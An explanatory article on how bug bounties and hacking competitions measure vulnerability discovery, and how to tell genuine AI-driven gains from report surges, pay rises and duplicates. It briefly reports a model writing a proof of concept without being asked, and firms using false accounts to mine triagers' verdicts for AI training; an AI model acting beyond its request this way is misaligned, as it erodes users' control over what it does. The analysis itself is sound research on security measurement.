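# AI-Assisted Bug Hunting: What Bug Bounty and Hacking Competition Results Show About Vulnerability Discovery

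## How do bug bounties and hacking competitions work, and where does AI come in?

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws in an organisation's software. Google, Microsoft, Apple and many smaller firms run one. Hacking competitions draw on the same skills but are timed and scored. Contestants break into a product, solve security puzzles, or enter a system they have built to find flaws on its own. Since early 2026, both bounties and competitions have reported record numbers of submissions and findings. AI came into common use in this work over the same period, but the records reflect several factors besides what AI can do, so some terms are needed to separate them.

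### Bugs, vulnerabilities and severity

A bug is any mistake that makes software work incorrectly. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule, for instance by reading data they have no right to see or taking a service offline. Printing the wrong date on an invoice is only a bug in a shop's website, but showing one customer another customer's invoices is a vulnerability.

The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, keeps the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, in which each entry is called a CVE. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw with no security impact should not get an entry. Software makers, open-source projects, researchers and bounty platforms can all issue CVEs, so the yearly total depends on how readily they file as well as on how many flaws they know of. To decide whether two problems count as separate vulnerabilities,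 the rules suggest asking whether the vendor can fix them independently. If a memory error occurs only when an arithmetic error comes first, the pair counts as one vulnerability.

Severity is a rating of how much harm a vulnerability could do. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a US government page, warns that CVSS is not a measure of risk. The database's own scores cover only the innate features of a flaw, so a program that hardly anyone uses can have a vulnerability with a high score. Its staff also assume the worst when a vendor withholds details, and they give a vulnerability a 10.0 if the vendor has published nothing about it. An increase in critical ratings can therefore be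 partly due to vendors annou­ncing more vulnerabilities with few details.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about when someone demonstrates or exploits it. The term refers only to the maker's lack of knowledge, so a zero-day can be quite minor.

### The life of a report

Most vendors (the firms whose software is under test) hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to run their bounty. In the arrangement described in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the vendor decides which systems are in scope and how much each kind of finding earns, and the platform decides who may take part and on what terms. The platform also receives the reports, checks them, settles disputes and passes on the money. Google and some other large companies do all of this themselves.

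Suppose a researcher notices the invoice problem above. She checks that the shop's website is in scope, confirms the flaw using her own accounts, and sends in a report with a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the vulnerability is real. So far she has done all the work. The report then enters triage, the process of checking which reports are real, new and serious. On programmes that pay for this service, the platform's analysts check the report first. One analyst explains in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* that the team removes informative, duplicate and not-applicable reports and passes the valid ones to the vendor. The vendor may well check again. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's handbook for its own staff, tells them to "trust but verify" the platform's work, then calculate a severity score and open an internal ticket for the repair.

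HackerOne's *Report States* gives the possible endings, each with its effect on the researcher's reputation score:

| Outcome | Meaning | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vulnerability was real and the vendor has dealt with it | +7 |
| Duplicate | Someone had already reported it, or the vendor already knew | +2, 0 or −5, depending on how the original report ended |
| Informative | The information is correct but calls for no action, often because the system is out of scope or the vendor accepts the risk | 0 |
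| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible problem and no security effect | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is abusive or unintelligible | −10 |

A report is valid if the programme has confirmed the vulnerability it describes, and the valid share is valid reports divided by all reports received. A duplicate report describes a real vulnerability that the programme already knew about, so whoever publishes a valid share has to decide whether to count duplicates as valid.

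The labels are also human judgements. Oyama and colleagues describe a case where the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and triagers closed the reports as informative, because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of very similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes and found that reporters with higher reputations did better in borderline cases. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on which reports are sampled. Programmes had accepted 86% of the 9,942 publicly disclosed reports in that study, a share that is presumably high because people seldom publish their failures. At Google, most incoming reports lead to no product bug, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), which used the company's internal records.

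The researcher risks her time, and the vendor pays for nearly everything else: the bounty, the repair, the platform's fee, and the reading of every report, including the worthless ones. Figures for platform fees are hard to find, but Joshua Rogers, a researcher who handled the browser maker Opera's bounty for two years, mentions in passing a company that pays Bugcrowd about $30,000 a year. AI first caused trouble in the reading of reports. A language model can produce a convincing report in moments, while disproving it can take a maintainer hours, as Zheng and colleagues describe. Such plausible but wrong or worthless reports are commonly called AI slop.

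### Why only the first report earns money

Usually, only the first valid report of a flaw earns a bounty. The vendor is paying for information, and once it knows about the invoice flaw, a second report gives it nothing more to fix. Paying for every report would also invite cheating, since a finder could ask nine friends to submit the same flaw. Splitting one reward among all the finders has the same weakness, because each extra report would earn another share.

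Google's *Duplicates* says researchers can miss out on a reward because someone else reported the same flaw days, hours or, in one case, seconds earlier. As partial compensation, Google offers research grants that it pays even if the researcher finds nothing. Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw takes judgement. Anderson's *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, written for the platform Intigriti, suggests asking whether the fix for one would have fixed the other. HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* makes an exception when one mistake recurs throughout a website, saying the programme should pay the first three reports in full and then perhaps a single bonus for the rest. The number of paid reports is therefore only a rough guide to the number of distinct vulnerabilities.

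Bug hunters compete to find the same flaws, so an influx of newcomers leads to many duplicate reports. Oyama and colleagues cite earlier research showing that duplicates rose disproportionately as the number of researchers grew during the COVID-19 period. A similar rise seems likely when thousands of people use the same few AI models on the same targets.

### Three kinds of competition

Pwn2Own is the best-known contest in which people attack real products. The Zero Day Initiative, the vulnerability-buying arm of the security company Trend Micro, runs it several times a year. The rules for Berlin in May 2026 required targets to have every available update installed. Contestants went in random order, with three ten-minute attempts each, and had to use vulnerabilities unknown to both the vendor and the organiser. The first to succeed against a target won the full prize, which ranged from $20,000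 for some targets to $250,000 for Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs virtual computers. Winners handed over their method, and the organiser passed the details to the vendor. If part of an attack relied on a known flaw, which competitions call a collision, the organiser could cut the prize. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) records a collision in which a contestant broke into Red Hat Linux with two bugs, one of them already known, and received $7,000.

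A success at Pwn2Own is very strong evidence that a single finding is real, since the attack works in front of judges on a current product. It is little guide to how much effort the finding took, because the ten minutes test a finished attack, and the search for the flaw happened beforehand, in private, with or without AI. Totals are also hard to compare from year to year, because the organiser picks the targets and limits entries, which can leave out attacks that people had ready. After an overwhelming number of registrations for Berlin, Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, announced a cap of 80 entries for October and required at least $15,000 in past earnings from the Zero Day Initiative, with room for up to ten newcomers.

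In capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), players attack small programs or websites built for the contest instead of real products. The organisers give each one a deliberate weakness and hide a string of text, the flag, behind it. Players score by retrieving the flag. Everyone faces the same tasks and every task has a definite answer, so a CTF is a good test of how fast someone can solve problems of a known type. It is a poor test of how well they can discover flaws in real software because, unlike a researcher reading a million lines of working code, players know that a flaw exists and that someone meant it to be found.

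CTF scores are also no longer a good measure of a human competitor's skill. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginners' contest whose organisers saw no need for an AI policy because they thought language models were not much help. The researchers later built a system that solved twenty of the puzzles in under ten minutes. The system described in *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) won a live student event at Florida State University in November 2025, by 215 points to 205. Even an AI system's score depends partly on abilities that have little to do with spotting weaknesses. In the experiments in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), AI systems commonly failed because they could not work through several steps in a browser or wait for a service to respond.

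In some hacking competitions, automated systems compete without human players. The largest of these so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the final worked. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention, searching real open-source projects for vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, most of them written by hand so that no model could have been trained on them. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credit.

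Unlike in a bug bounty, the number of planted flaws and the budget for finding them are known in this design. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that had not been planted, but the total number of those is unknown. DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is loose because a task is not a vulnerability and some tasks contained no planted flaw. The scoring also rewarded repair more than discovery, with up to six points for a patch and two for proving a flaw.

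Scores from different rounds are even harder to compare. DARPA reports that the share of planted vulnerabilities found rose from 37% in the 2024 semifinal to 86% in the final, but only seven of 42 teams reached the final, and they worked under looser technical limits. A similar contest in 2014–2016, the Cyber Grand Challenge, used purpose-built programs on a special operating system, so its scores can't serve as a baseline either.

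### Where AI comes in

AI can help at nearly any stage of finding and reporting a bug. A model can read source code and point to a suspicious passage. It can work out what caused a failure that a person has already noticed and whether an attacker could reach it. It can also help build the proof of concept, or just write the report. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, separates these roles, which matters because improving a report's English is not the same as finding a vulnerability. Below, "AI-assisted" means that a person used AI for some part of the work, and "AI-discovered" means that an AI system identified the vulnerability first, whoever submitted it.

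A model can also run the whole process as an agent. Software around the model lets it use tools, read the results and try again after a wrong guess, with little or no human direction. Macaulay and colleagues credit this loop with letting models solve the types of puzzle that earlier models could not.

Figures for how common AI has become differ enormously, mostly because they count different things, and none of those below measures the share of vulnerabilities that AI discovered. In a Bugcrowd survey of 2,000 researchers, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 80% of Ethical Hackers Now Use AI*, 82% used it in their work. Someone who automates a dull chore counts the same in that figure as someone whose agent does the hunting. Wordfence, which runs a bounty for the WordPress publishing system, counts reports instead of people. According to its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability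 Research* (2026), the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the spring. *Copilot or Culprit?* finds AI involved in only 8.3% of open-source bug reports in the third quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% in 2024.

### What "step change" means

People who speak of a step change in bug hunting may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that programmes receive many more reports. Oyama and colleagues note that Bugcrowd cited a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks. A queue can grow that much without anyone finding more bugs, and Bugcrowd cited the figure to explain a crackdown on mass-submitted junk.

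A much stronger claim is that researchers find more serious vulnerabilities for the same effort. This claim matters most to people who defend software, but bounty statistics are badly suited to testing it because programmes record reports and payments, not the hours or computing bills behind them. Totals can rise without any researcher getting better if more people join or the pay improves. Wang and colleagues saw high-value findings increase after Google raised its top rewards in July 2024, before AI tools for reporting bugs became common.

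Another claim is that AI finds new kinds of flaws that people and older tools missed altogether. Either this claim or the claim about effort can be true without the other. For example, a system might find only familiar mistakes but with a tenth of the effort, or it might find a single strange flaw only after an enormous search.

Macaulay and colleagues report that CTF players widely describe a step change around January and February 2026. Their accounts concern puzzles, and the change may or may not extend to finding bugs in real software.

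From here on, a "step change" means a lasting jump above the earlier trend in distinct, serious vulnerabilities found per unit of effort that isn't explained by more people, higher pay or more targets. "Distinct" excludes duplicates. "Serious" normally means high or critical on the CVSS scale, the threshold Oyama and colleagues also use. Effort can be a researcher's hours or the money spent on computing for an AI system, and a gain in one may hide a loss in the other. For example, a researcher who spends thousands of dollars on a model and finds twice as many vulnerabilities in a week has saved time, but not necessarily money.

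## How can a real gain in discovery be told from hype?

Bounty programmes don't record effort, so nobody can directly check their figures for a step change. Platforms and AI companies mostly publish totals, and some totals are much better evidence than others.

### Five measures, from weakest to strongest

The usual measures, from weakest to strongest, are raw reports, valid reports, distinct valid reports, serious ones, and serious ones per hour or dollar.

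Raw counts mostly reflect how easy and tempting it is to send a report, with or without AI. The security company Sophos reports that the developers of TYPO3, a web publishing system, used to get about five security reports a week. By the summer of 2020, they were getting 10 to 15. Then someone pointed out that one of the project's servers revealed its version number, which isn't a vulnerability, and TYPO3 decided to send a small branded gift as thanks. Submissions then surged in February 2021.

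An AI model's raw output can mislead in the same way. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) ran seven models in 84 searches of the core of Windows. Kimi caused 129 crashes, which led to about 15 distinct bugs, while Grok caused 55 crashes, which led to 25.

Counting only valid reports removes the junk, but the valid share depends on whether the total includes undecided cases. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, accepts 40, rejects 40 and leaves 20 undecided. Its valid share is 50% of decided reports, or 40% of all reports. The next year it again receives 100, but accepts 36, rejects 24 and leaves 40 undecided. The valid share rises to 60% of decided reports but falls to 36% of all reports. *Copilot or Culprit?* similarly finds that AI-involved reports in open source have a rising valid share among decided cases, but that their valid share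 of all reports is no better than that of other reports because uncertain verdicts have become more common.

Removing duplicates matters more when many people use the same models. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" on the project's security mailing list. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, new Linux documentation says that several researchers using AI tend to find the same bugs at once, often on the same day. A count of unique bugs can still contain duplicates. The Windows benchmark counted 248 unique bugs among 334 reports, but it removed duplicates only within each model's reports, so a bug found by three models would count three times.

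A count of serious findings is better still, provided that the person rating them is reliable and has no stake in the result. Severity is only one measure of value. Google's reviewers separately record how sensitive the affected system is, how severe the attack is, and whether the report is exceptionally good, so a rise in "high-value" bugs could reflect any of these. Using a language model to rate the findings introduces other errors. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines how these models misjudge CVSS severity in bounty reports.

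Serious findings per hour or per dollar come closest to measuring a step change, but the ranking of models depends on which ratio is used. In the Windows benchmark, Grok found 25 bugs and DeepSeek found 19, but DeepSeek's bugs had a higher estimated bounty value ($68,000 against $57,500) and cost a twentieth as much to find. At $11 per bug, DeepSeek was the cheapest of the seven models. A model called SoL found 51 bugs for about $1,500 in just the first part of its searches, at more than twice DeepSeek's cost per bug. These figures don't include what a software maker will pay its own staff to check the reports.

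### Candidates, validated findings and working exploits

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) try to account for those missing costs in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. "Bugonomics" is their name for the economics of finding, proving, prioritising and fixing security flaws. They complain that people use "bug" for several products with very different values.

A candidate report is a notice from a model or another system that a security flaw may exist. The flaw becomes an accepted vulnerability, or validated finding, when the maintainer or the responsible security team confirms it. An accepted vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker has a credible way to use it. The most advanced stage is an exploit chain, which combines vulnerabilities and techniques to give an attacker access or control under real conditions.

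The main example is a search of the Firefox browser by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 code files and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. That is about five reports for each accepted vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one. The other 90 reports were not necessarily wrong, since Mozilla would not count a genuine bug with no security effect as a vulnerability. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to build exploits. Two succeeded, in a test environment with some security features removed, and Firefox's normal defences would have mitigated both. The campaign's yield therefore depends on whether one counts reports (112), accepted vulnerabilities (22), high-severity vulnerabilities (14) or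 working exploits (two, or arguably zero given those defences).

The paper's cost formula is simple:

cost per validated finding = (cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of candidates × share confirmed)

The second cost, checking the reports, may well be the larger one. Anthropic did not publish what the Firefox search cost, so Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for the model and the software around it, or $227–$909 per accepted vulnerability. They also assume an expert needs half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all 112 reports would add $255–$2,545 per accepted vulnerability. These are guesses made to test the formula, but on most combinations of them, counting only the AI's work would leave out a large part of the total cost. Proving how much harm a flaw could do, preparing a patch and releasing it would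 add more.

Counting only the successful run can make a finding look cheaper still. Anthropic reported that the run in which its Mythos Preview model found a long-lived flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50. But that was one of a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost was at most about $417 to $833 per unchecked finding. Anthropic says the $50 figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

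To make such claims comparable, the paper proposes sixteen fields that every report on an AI bug-hunting campaign should contain at a minimum. The grouping here is added for readability:

| What the fields describe | Minimum fields |
|---|---|
| Volume and accuracy | Raw candidates; candidates after removing duplicates; reports submitted; findings accepted; candidates reviewed per accepted finding |
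| Value of the findings | Spread of severity ratings; whether an attacker could exploit them; supporting evidence, such as a way to reproduce the flaw |
| Human work | Hours spent validating; hours spent assessing impact; hours of maintainers' review |
| Cost of the search | Time to the first useful finding; number of runs and cost of failed ones; engineering work on the software around the model; spending on computing and tools |
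| Result | Whether a patch and tests exist |

Engineering work is on the list because people can build so much knowledge of one type of flaw into the surrounding software that the model has little left to discover. That may be a good way to clean up a codebase, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do elsewhere.

The Firefox campaign supplies the reports, acceptances and severity ratings, but not the search cost or the hours spent checking. A bounty programme couldn't fill in all the fields, because only the researcher knows how many candidates were discarded, how many runs failed and what the model cost.

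### What higher pay did at Google

Higher rewards are the rival explanation with the best evidence. In July 2024, the Google and Alphabet programme raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than a decade without a substantial change. Wang and colleagues compared the eighteen months before the increase with the six months after it, stopping there to exclude the effect of AI tools. Their data covered 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers, excluding any from special grants or events. For comparison, they used 367 vulnerabilities from two other Google programmes whose posted rewards had stayed about the same.

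Distinct vulnerabilities rose 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, while those in the comparison programmes rose 11%. The average payment per bug had risen 177%, so a 1% increase in pay was associated with only about 0.2% more bugs. That weak response is consistent with an earlier estimate, cited by Oyama and colleagues, from more than 3,800 programme-months of HackerOne data.

The best findings responded much more. High-severity vulnerabilities rose by roughly 55%, and reports that reviewers marked as exceptional more than tripled. Bugs in Google's most sensitive systems went from about one every three months to more than three a month. (That is only about 20 bugs in the six months after the change, so the exact multiple means little.)

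The evidence that pay caused the increase is also stronger for the most valuable bugs than for the total. A test for a sudden break in July 2024 was inconclusive for the total. When the researchers removed bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme that October, the increase in the total disappeared, but the increases in bugs on sensitive systems and in exceptional reports remained.

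The number of newcomers barely changed, but a few very productive ones arrived, possibly from competing programmes, and veterans found more of the high-value bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional bug hunters respond to pay, while people who happen to find flaws in products they use mostly don't. If so, some veterans could have found the valuable bugs earlier but hadn't thought them worth the effort.

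So distinct, serious vulnerabilities, the fourth measure on the list, can rise without any improvement in tools. This makes it harder to attribute gains in later bounty records to AI, because Apple and other firms raised their rewards substantially in 2025. Pesoli and colleagues note that Google paid out more than $17 million that year, over 40% more than in 2024. One can't tell from that total alone how much of the increase came from more findings and how much from higher rewards.

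### What more people did during the pandemic

Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, studied a surge in the number of researchers rather than in their pay. They used Bugcrowd's internal records to compare March to May 2020, when the first lockdowns left many people without their usual work, with the same months of other years. The number of active researchers rose by 72% in a year.

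| March to May | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 21,157 | 53,098 | +151% |
| Valid reports, including duplicates | 9,525 | 25,864 | +172% |
| Distinct valid reports | 3,444 | 4,232 | +23% |
| Active private programmes | 271 | 517 | +91% |

Valid reports grew faster than total reports, so the valid share rose from 45% to 49%. Distinct vulnerabilities grew by 23%, hardly more than the 21% of the year before, and nearly all the other additional valid reports were duplicates. The first two rows alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that bug hunters were getting much better. The chance that a valid report would earn money fell from 36% to 16%.

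The pattern was clearest in public programmes, which anyone can join. Valid reports there more than tripled, from 5,417 to 17,429, while distinct vulnerabilities rose only from 1,109 to 1,145. Almost all of the growth in distinct vulnerabilities therefore came from private programmes, which researchers join by invitation. The number of active private programmes had nearly doubled, so much of the 23% growth in distinct vulnerabilities may have come from having more software to search.

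Beginners can have a high share of valid reports by finding the same bugs as everyone else, so claims about what AI does for them need care. Of the reports from people who joined in the spring of 2020, 53% were valid, compared with 32% for those who had joined a year earlier. Yet over the whole of 2020, only 7% of the valid reports from that year's newcomers earned the reward for being the first to report a bug. The surge also didn't last, and in the spring of 2021 the 2020 recruits sent 89% fewer reports than a year before.

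AI may not produce the same crowding. Someone can point an agent at a neglected programme as easily as at a popular one, whereas most pandemic newcomers had no access to private programmes at first. Zrahia and colleagues argue that if the number of programmes had kept up with the number of researchers, distinct findings in 2020 could have been more than double what they were. They think there are always more vulnerabilities to find. Google's later record gives some reason to doubt this, since bugs in its most sensitive systems tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the more accessible ones. If a target does start to run out of vulnerabilities, the number of distinct findings could stay flat even as the people or systems searching it improve.

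### Wider scope, changed standards and publicity

Adding products to a bounty gives researchers more places to find bugs, and recently added products may be easier to break because fewer people have tested them. In 2025 Google added AI products to one of the two programmes that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison. Exceptional reports in the comparison programmes then increased, and most of the additional ones concerned the new AI products. Readers of a headline total can easily confuse bugs *in* AI products with bugs found *by* AI. A fairer comparison over time would count only findings in software that was in scope throughout.

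The meaning of "valid" can also change. The curl project, for example, has raised its standard for low-severity flaws. A stricter standard lowers the valid share if researchers keep sending the same reports, but it may raise the share if they stop sending weak ones. Neither result means that anyone has become better or worse at finding vulnerabilities. How duplicates are treated can make an even larger difference. In the pandemic data, the valid share is 49% if duplicates are counted as valid and 8% if they are left out.

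Companies that sell AI tools also choose which campaigns to announce, and Pesoli and colleagues point out that failed searches and overwhelming numbers of false alarms are much less likely to reach the public. (Two of the three authors are affiliated with Bynario, whose own work in this area the paper cites, so they have a stake too.) A few spectacular successes, even if real, don't show how much these tools usually find. Publicity presumably also raises report counts by prompting people to try the advertised tools on bug bounty programs.

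Pesoli and colleagues consider a bug's age a poor measure of quality, since an old mistake in code that no attacker can reach matters less than a two-week-old flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet. Yet announcements often stress that a model found a bug ten or twenty years old. Age shows only that the flaw was still in the public code, and private attackers may have known about it for years.

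Demonstrations on known vulnerabilities deserve similar caution. A model that finds a published flaw after someone has pointed it at the right part of the program has skipped most of the search. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look for flaws in mobile apps, argues that scoring agents against a fixed list of known flaws measures only how well they rediscover those flaws.

### An invented example

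In this invented example, a programme's reports double from one quarter to the next, while rewards and scope stay the same. Triage takes one hour per report, which is within the range Pesoli and colleagues assume. The increase could come from twice as many people taking part, or from the same people working the same hours with better tools.

| | Before | More people | Better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
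| Researchers | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Hours spent hunting | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Reports | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Valid reports, including duplicates | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Valid share | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Duplicates | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Distinct valid reports | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Distinct serious findings | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Triage hours | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Triage hours per serious finding | 20 | 33 | 20 |
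| Serious findings per 1,000 hunting hours | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Reports, valid share and total triage hours are the same in both versions, so they can't distinguish more people from better tools. The counts of duplicates, distinct findings and serious findings can. With more people, the programme does twice the triage for two extra serious findings. With better tools, it gets ten extra for the same doubling, so the triage time per serious finding stays the same. The last row shows the difference most clearly, but the programme can't calculate that figure.

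Real cases would be less clear-cut. If the hundred researchers with better tools all used the same model and so kept finding the same flaws, they might produce 100 duplicates, 60 distinct vulnerabilities and 12 serious ones. Every figure about the reports would then match the "more people" case, and the programme would need to notice that it still had only 100 researchers. Their rate would be 6 serious findings per 1,000 hours, a slight improvement on 5.

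Now suppose nobody's tools improve, but the programme raises its rewards and the original hundred researchers work twice as long. They could plausibly send 400 reports with 100 distinct vulnerabilities, 20 of them serious. Every figure the programme holds, including the number of researchers, would match "better tools", and the reward increase would be the only visible clue to the difference. But the hunting hours would have doubled to 4,000, so the rate would still be 5 serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 hours.

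The cost of AI matters even when the gain in discovery is real. If each of the 100 researchers with better tools spends $300 on AI, the group spends $30,000, or $3,000 for each of the ten extra serious findings. That may or may not be less than the value of the hours saved.

Without records of hours and spending, the best substitute is to hold other causes constant. Analysts can follow the same researchers over time and count only targets that were in scope throughout, under one definition of "valid". A comparison with similar programmes, like the one Wang and colleagues made, helps to separate the effect of a change in pay from a general trend. Competitions for automated systems can also fix the time and the budget, though only on targets the organisers choose. A step change has to last, so confirming a jump in one quarter takes at least another year of figures. Bugcrowd's distinct findings,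 for example, fell from 4,232 in the spring of 2020 to 3,821 a year later.

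## How much have bug bounty submissions grown, and how many are real?

By the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne was receiving more than twice as many reports as a year earlier. The number of vulnerabilities its customers confirmed and the amount they paid for them had grown much less. Other platforms publish less data, but most also report a surge in submissions.

All of these figures come from companies with something to sell. According to HackerOne's *Beyond the Noise*, more than 85% of the platform's programmes use its managed triage service, and in April 2026 HackerOne launched another product for checking large volumes of findings. HackenProof, which specialises in cryptocurrency projects, advertises its triage with the line "Most Submissions Are Noise." Intigriti has an AI tool that helps its triagers pick out invalid reports. Commercial interest can bias the figures either way, because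 a platform gains if customers think the queue is too noisy to handle alone but loses if they decide that bounties attract only junk. Payouts are harder to distort than claims about quality, because programmes normally pay only for reports they have accepted.

### Growth in reports

In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026), HackerOne's vice-president of operations, wrote in May that submissions across the industry had more than doubled since February 2026. In a November update, he added that the third quarter was HackerOne's busiest on record, 130% above the same quarter of 2025 and 22% above the second quarter of 2026. These figures put the second quarter of 2026 about 89% above the third quarter of 2025, so most of the increase had happened by June. Growth continued more slowly after that, and October's volume was just below September's peak.

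HackerOne had earlier told the Financial Times that submissions rose 76% in the year to March 2026 (*‘Never-ending’ AI slop strains corporate hacking reward schemes*). Some programmes grew faster. The software company Elastic received more reports in the first half of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents* (2026).

Not all of this growth is new. Jenkins (2026), in *Common AI misconceptions debugged!*, reports that submissions to Intigriti, where he is head of product, rose 328% from 2022 to 2025, an average of about 62% a year. Nearly all of that growth came before February 2026. HackerOne's 76% increase is only slightly above Intigriti's yearly average.

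The most quoted number, the 334% that Bugcrowd announced on 10 March 2026, measures how much its queues of reports awaiting a decision grew over three weeks. A queue can grow much faster than the number of reports arriving. Suppose a platform normally receives 1,000 reports a week, decides 1,000 and has 1,000 waiting. If arrivals rise to about 2,100 a week, roughly the doubling that HackerOne described, and staff keep working at the same speed, the queue will be 334% longer after three weeks.

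The Financial Times nevertheless reported that the number of reports Bugcrowd *received* had more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* repeated this. Bugcrowd may have given the newspaper a separate figure, but it seems more likely that somebody mistook a longer queue of reports for a rise in submissions.

| Platform | What it counted | Period | Increase |
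|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Reports received | Year to March 2026 | 76% |
| HackerOne | Reports received | Third quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | 130% |
| Intigriti | Reports received | 2022 to 2025 | 328% |
| Bugcrowd | Reports waiting for a decision | Three weeks to 10 March 2026 | 334% |
| Wordfence | Reports received | October 2025 to spring 2026 | 453% |

Figures from two other platforms show little about growth. HackenProof advertises more than 85,000 validated reports, but that total covers over nine years. The French platform YesWeHack's report (2026) covers its activity in 2025, so it stops just before the surge.

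### Why the platforms point to February

Lee's explanation is that more advanced AI models and tools came out that month. He doesn't name them, but one obvious candidate is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic used in its Firefox search. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) covered its release on 5 February and described how it behaved in tests. The model found no flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes documents, by reading the code or by fuzzing (feeding a program random or malformed data until it fails). It then found one by looking through the project's past changes. In another case it wrote a proof of concept without being asked.

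Bug hunters could use those skills immediately, which makes the timing plausible. Intigriti's submissions also peaked in February, which Jenkins attributes mainly to more reports per person. Bugcrowd's three weeks began in mid-February. Separate changes to rules or rewards are unlikely to have caused the same spike on three platforms with different customers.

But people were already joining bug bounty programs and using AI before the February models arrived, so Lee's timeline, which labels January "human-only" and February "AI-driven", is too neat. In an October 2025 press release, HackerOne (2025) said that 70% of the researchers it surveyed used AI tools, and it credited autonomous agents with several hundred valid reports. Intigriti's count of first-time submitters jumped in September 2025, and Wordfence's submission volume started to climb in October. The change in February was probably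 in how many reports one person could send.

Some of the surge came from security firms rather than bug hunters. Bugcrowd traced a number of accounts to firms that seemed to be training AI systems on its triage service. The firms sent thin reports from many false accounts and used the triagers' verdicts to teach their systems what counts as a valid finding. For that purpose, a rejected report is nearly as useful as an accepted one. Bugcrowd also blamed newcomers who didn't check their agents' output, and automated pipelines that sent near-identical reports in bulk. None of this would greatly increase the number of vulnerabilities found, however good the underlying models were.

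Jenkins concedes that submission data can't prove AI caused the growth at Intigriti. He infers it from the timing and the spread of AI security tools during 2025. The inference seems reasonable for the volume of reports, but it doesn't show whether the additional reports were any good.

### The valid share

HackerOne told the Financial Times that about 25% of reports described legitimate vulnerabilities, and that this share had held steady over the past year. If so, valid reports also rose by 76%. For every 100 reports the platform received a year earlier, 25 of them valid, it would now receive 176, 44 of them valid. Triagers would have 57 more invalid reports to read, and customers would have 19 more vulnerabilities to fix.

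Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* attributes the growth of the company's queue "almost entirely" to low-quality submissions. This contradicts HackerOne's account less than it seems to. When only 25% of reports are valid, most new reports will be invalid even if quality hasn't declined. The platforms disagree about whether the *additional* reports were worse than the old ones. Bugcrowd says they were, at least during those three weeks, while HackerOne's steady share of valid reports implies that they weren't.

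Intigriti's account agrees with HackerOne's. Jenkins writes that quality dipped in 2024 but has been steady since the start of 2025. He doesn't give an overall percentage of valid reports, but puts it at about 15% for a typical newcomer. He thinks AI hasn't changed that rate but has made newcomers faster, so someone who used to send two reports now sends five in the same time.

Over the same period, however, newcomers' reports grew until they equalled those of established researchers. If only 15% of newcomers' reports are valid, their growing share of submissions should have lowered the overall valid share unless established researchers improved. For example, if 35% of established researchers' reports are valid, the overall valid share would fall from 28% to 25% as newcomers went from sending a third of the reports to sending half. Jenkins calls the valid share "broadly consistent", which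 could include a three-point decline. Alternatively, experienced researchers may have become more accurate.

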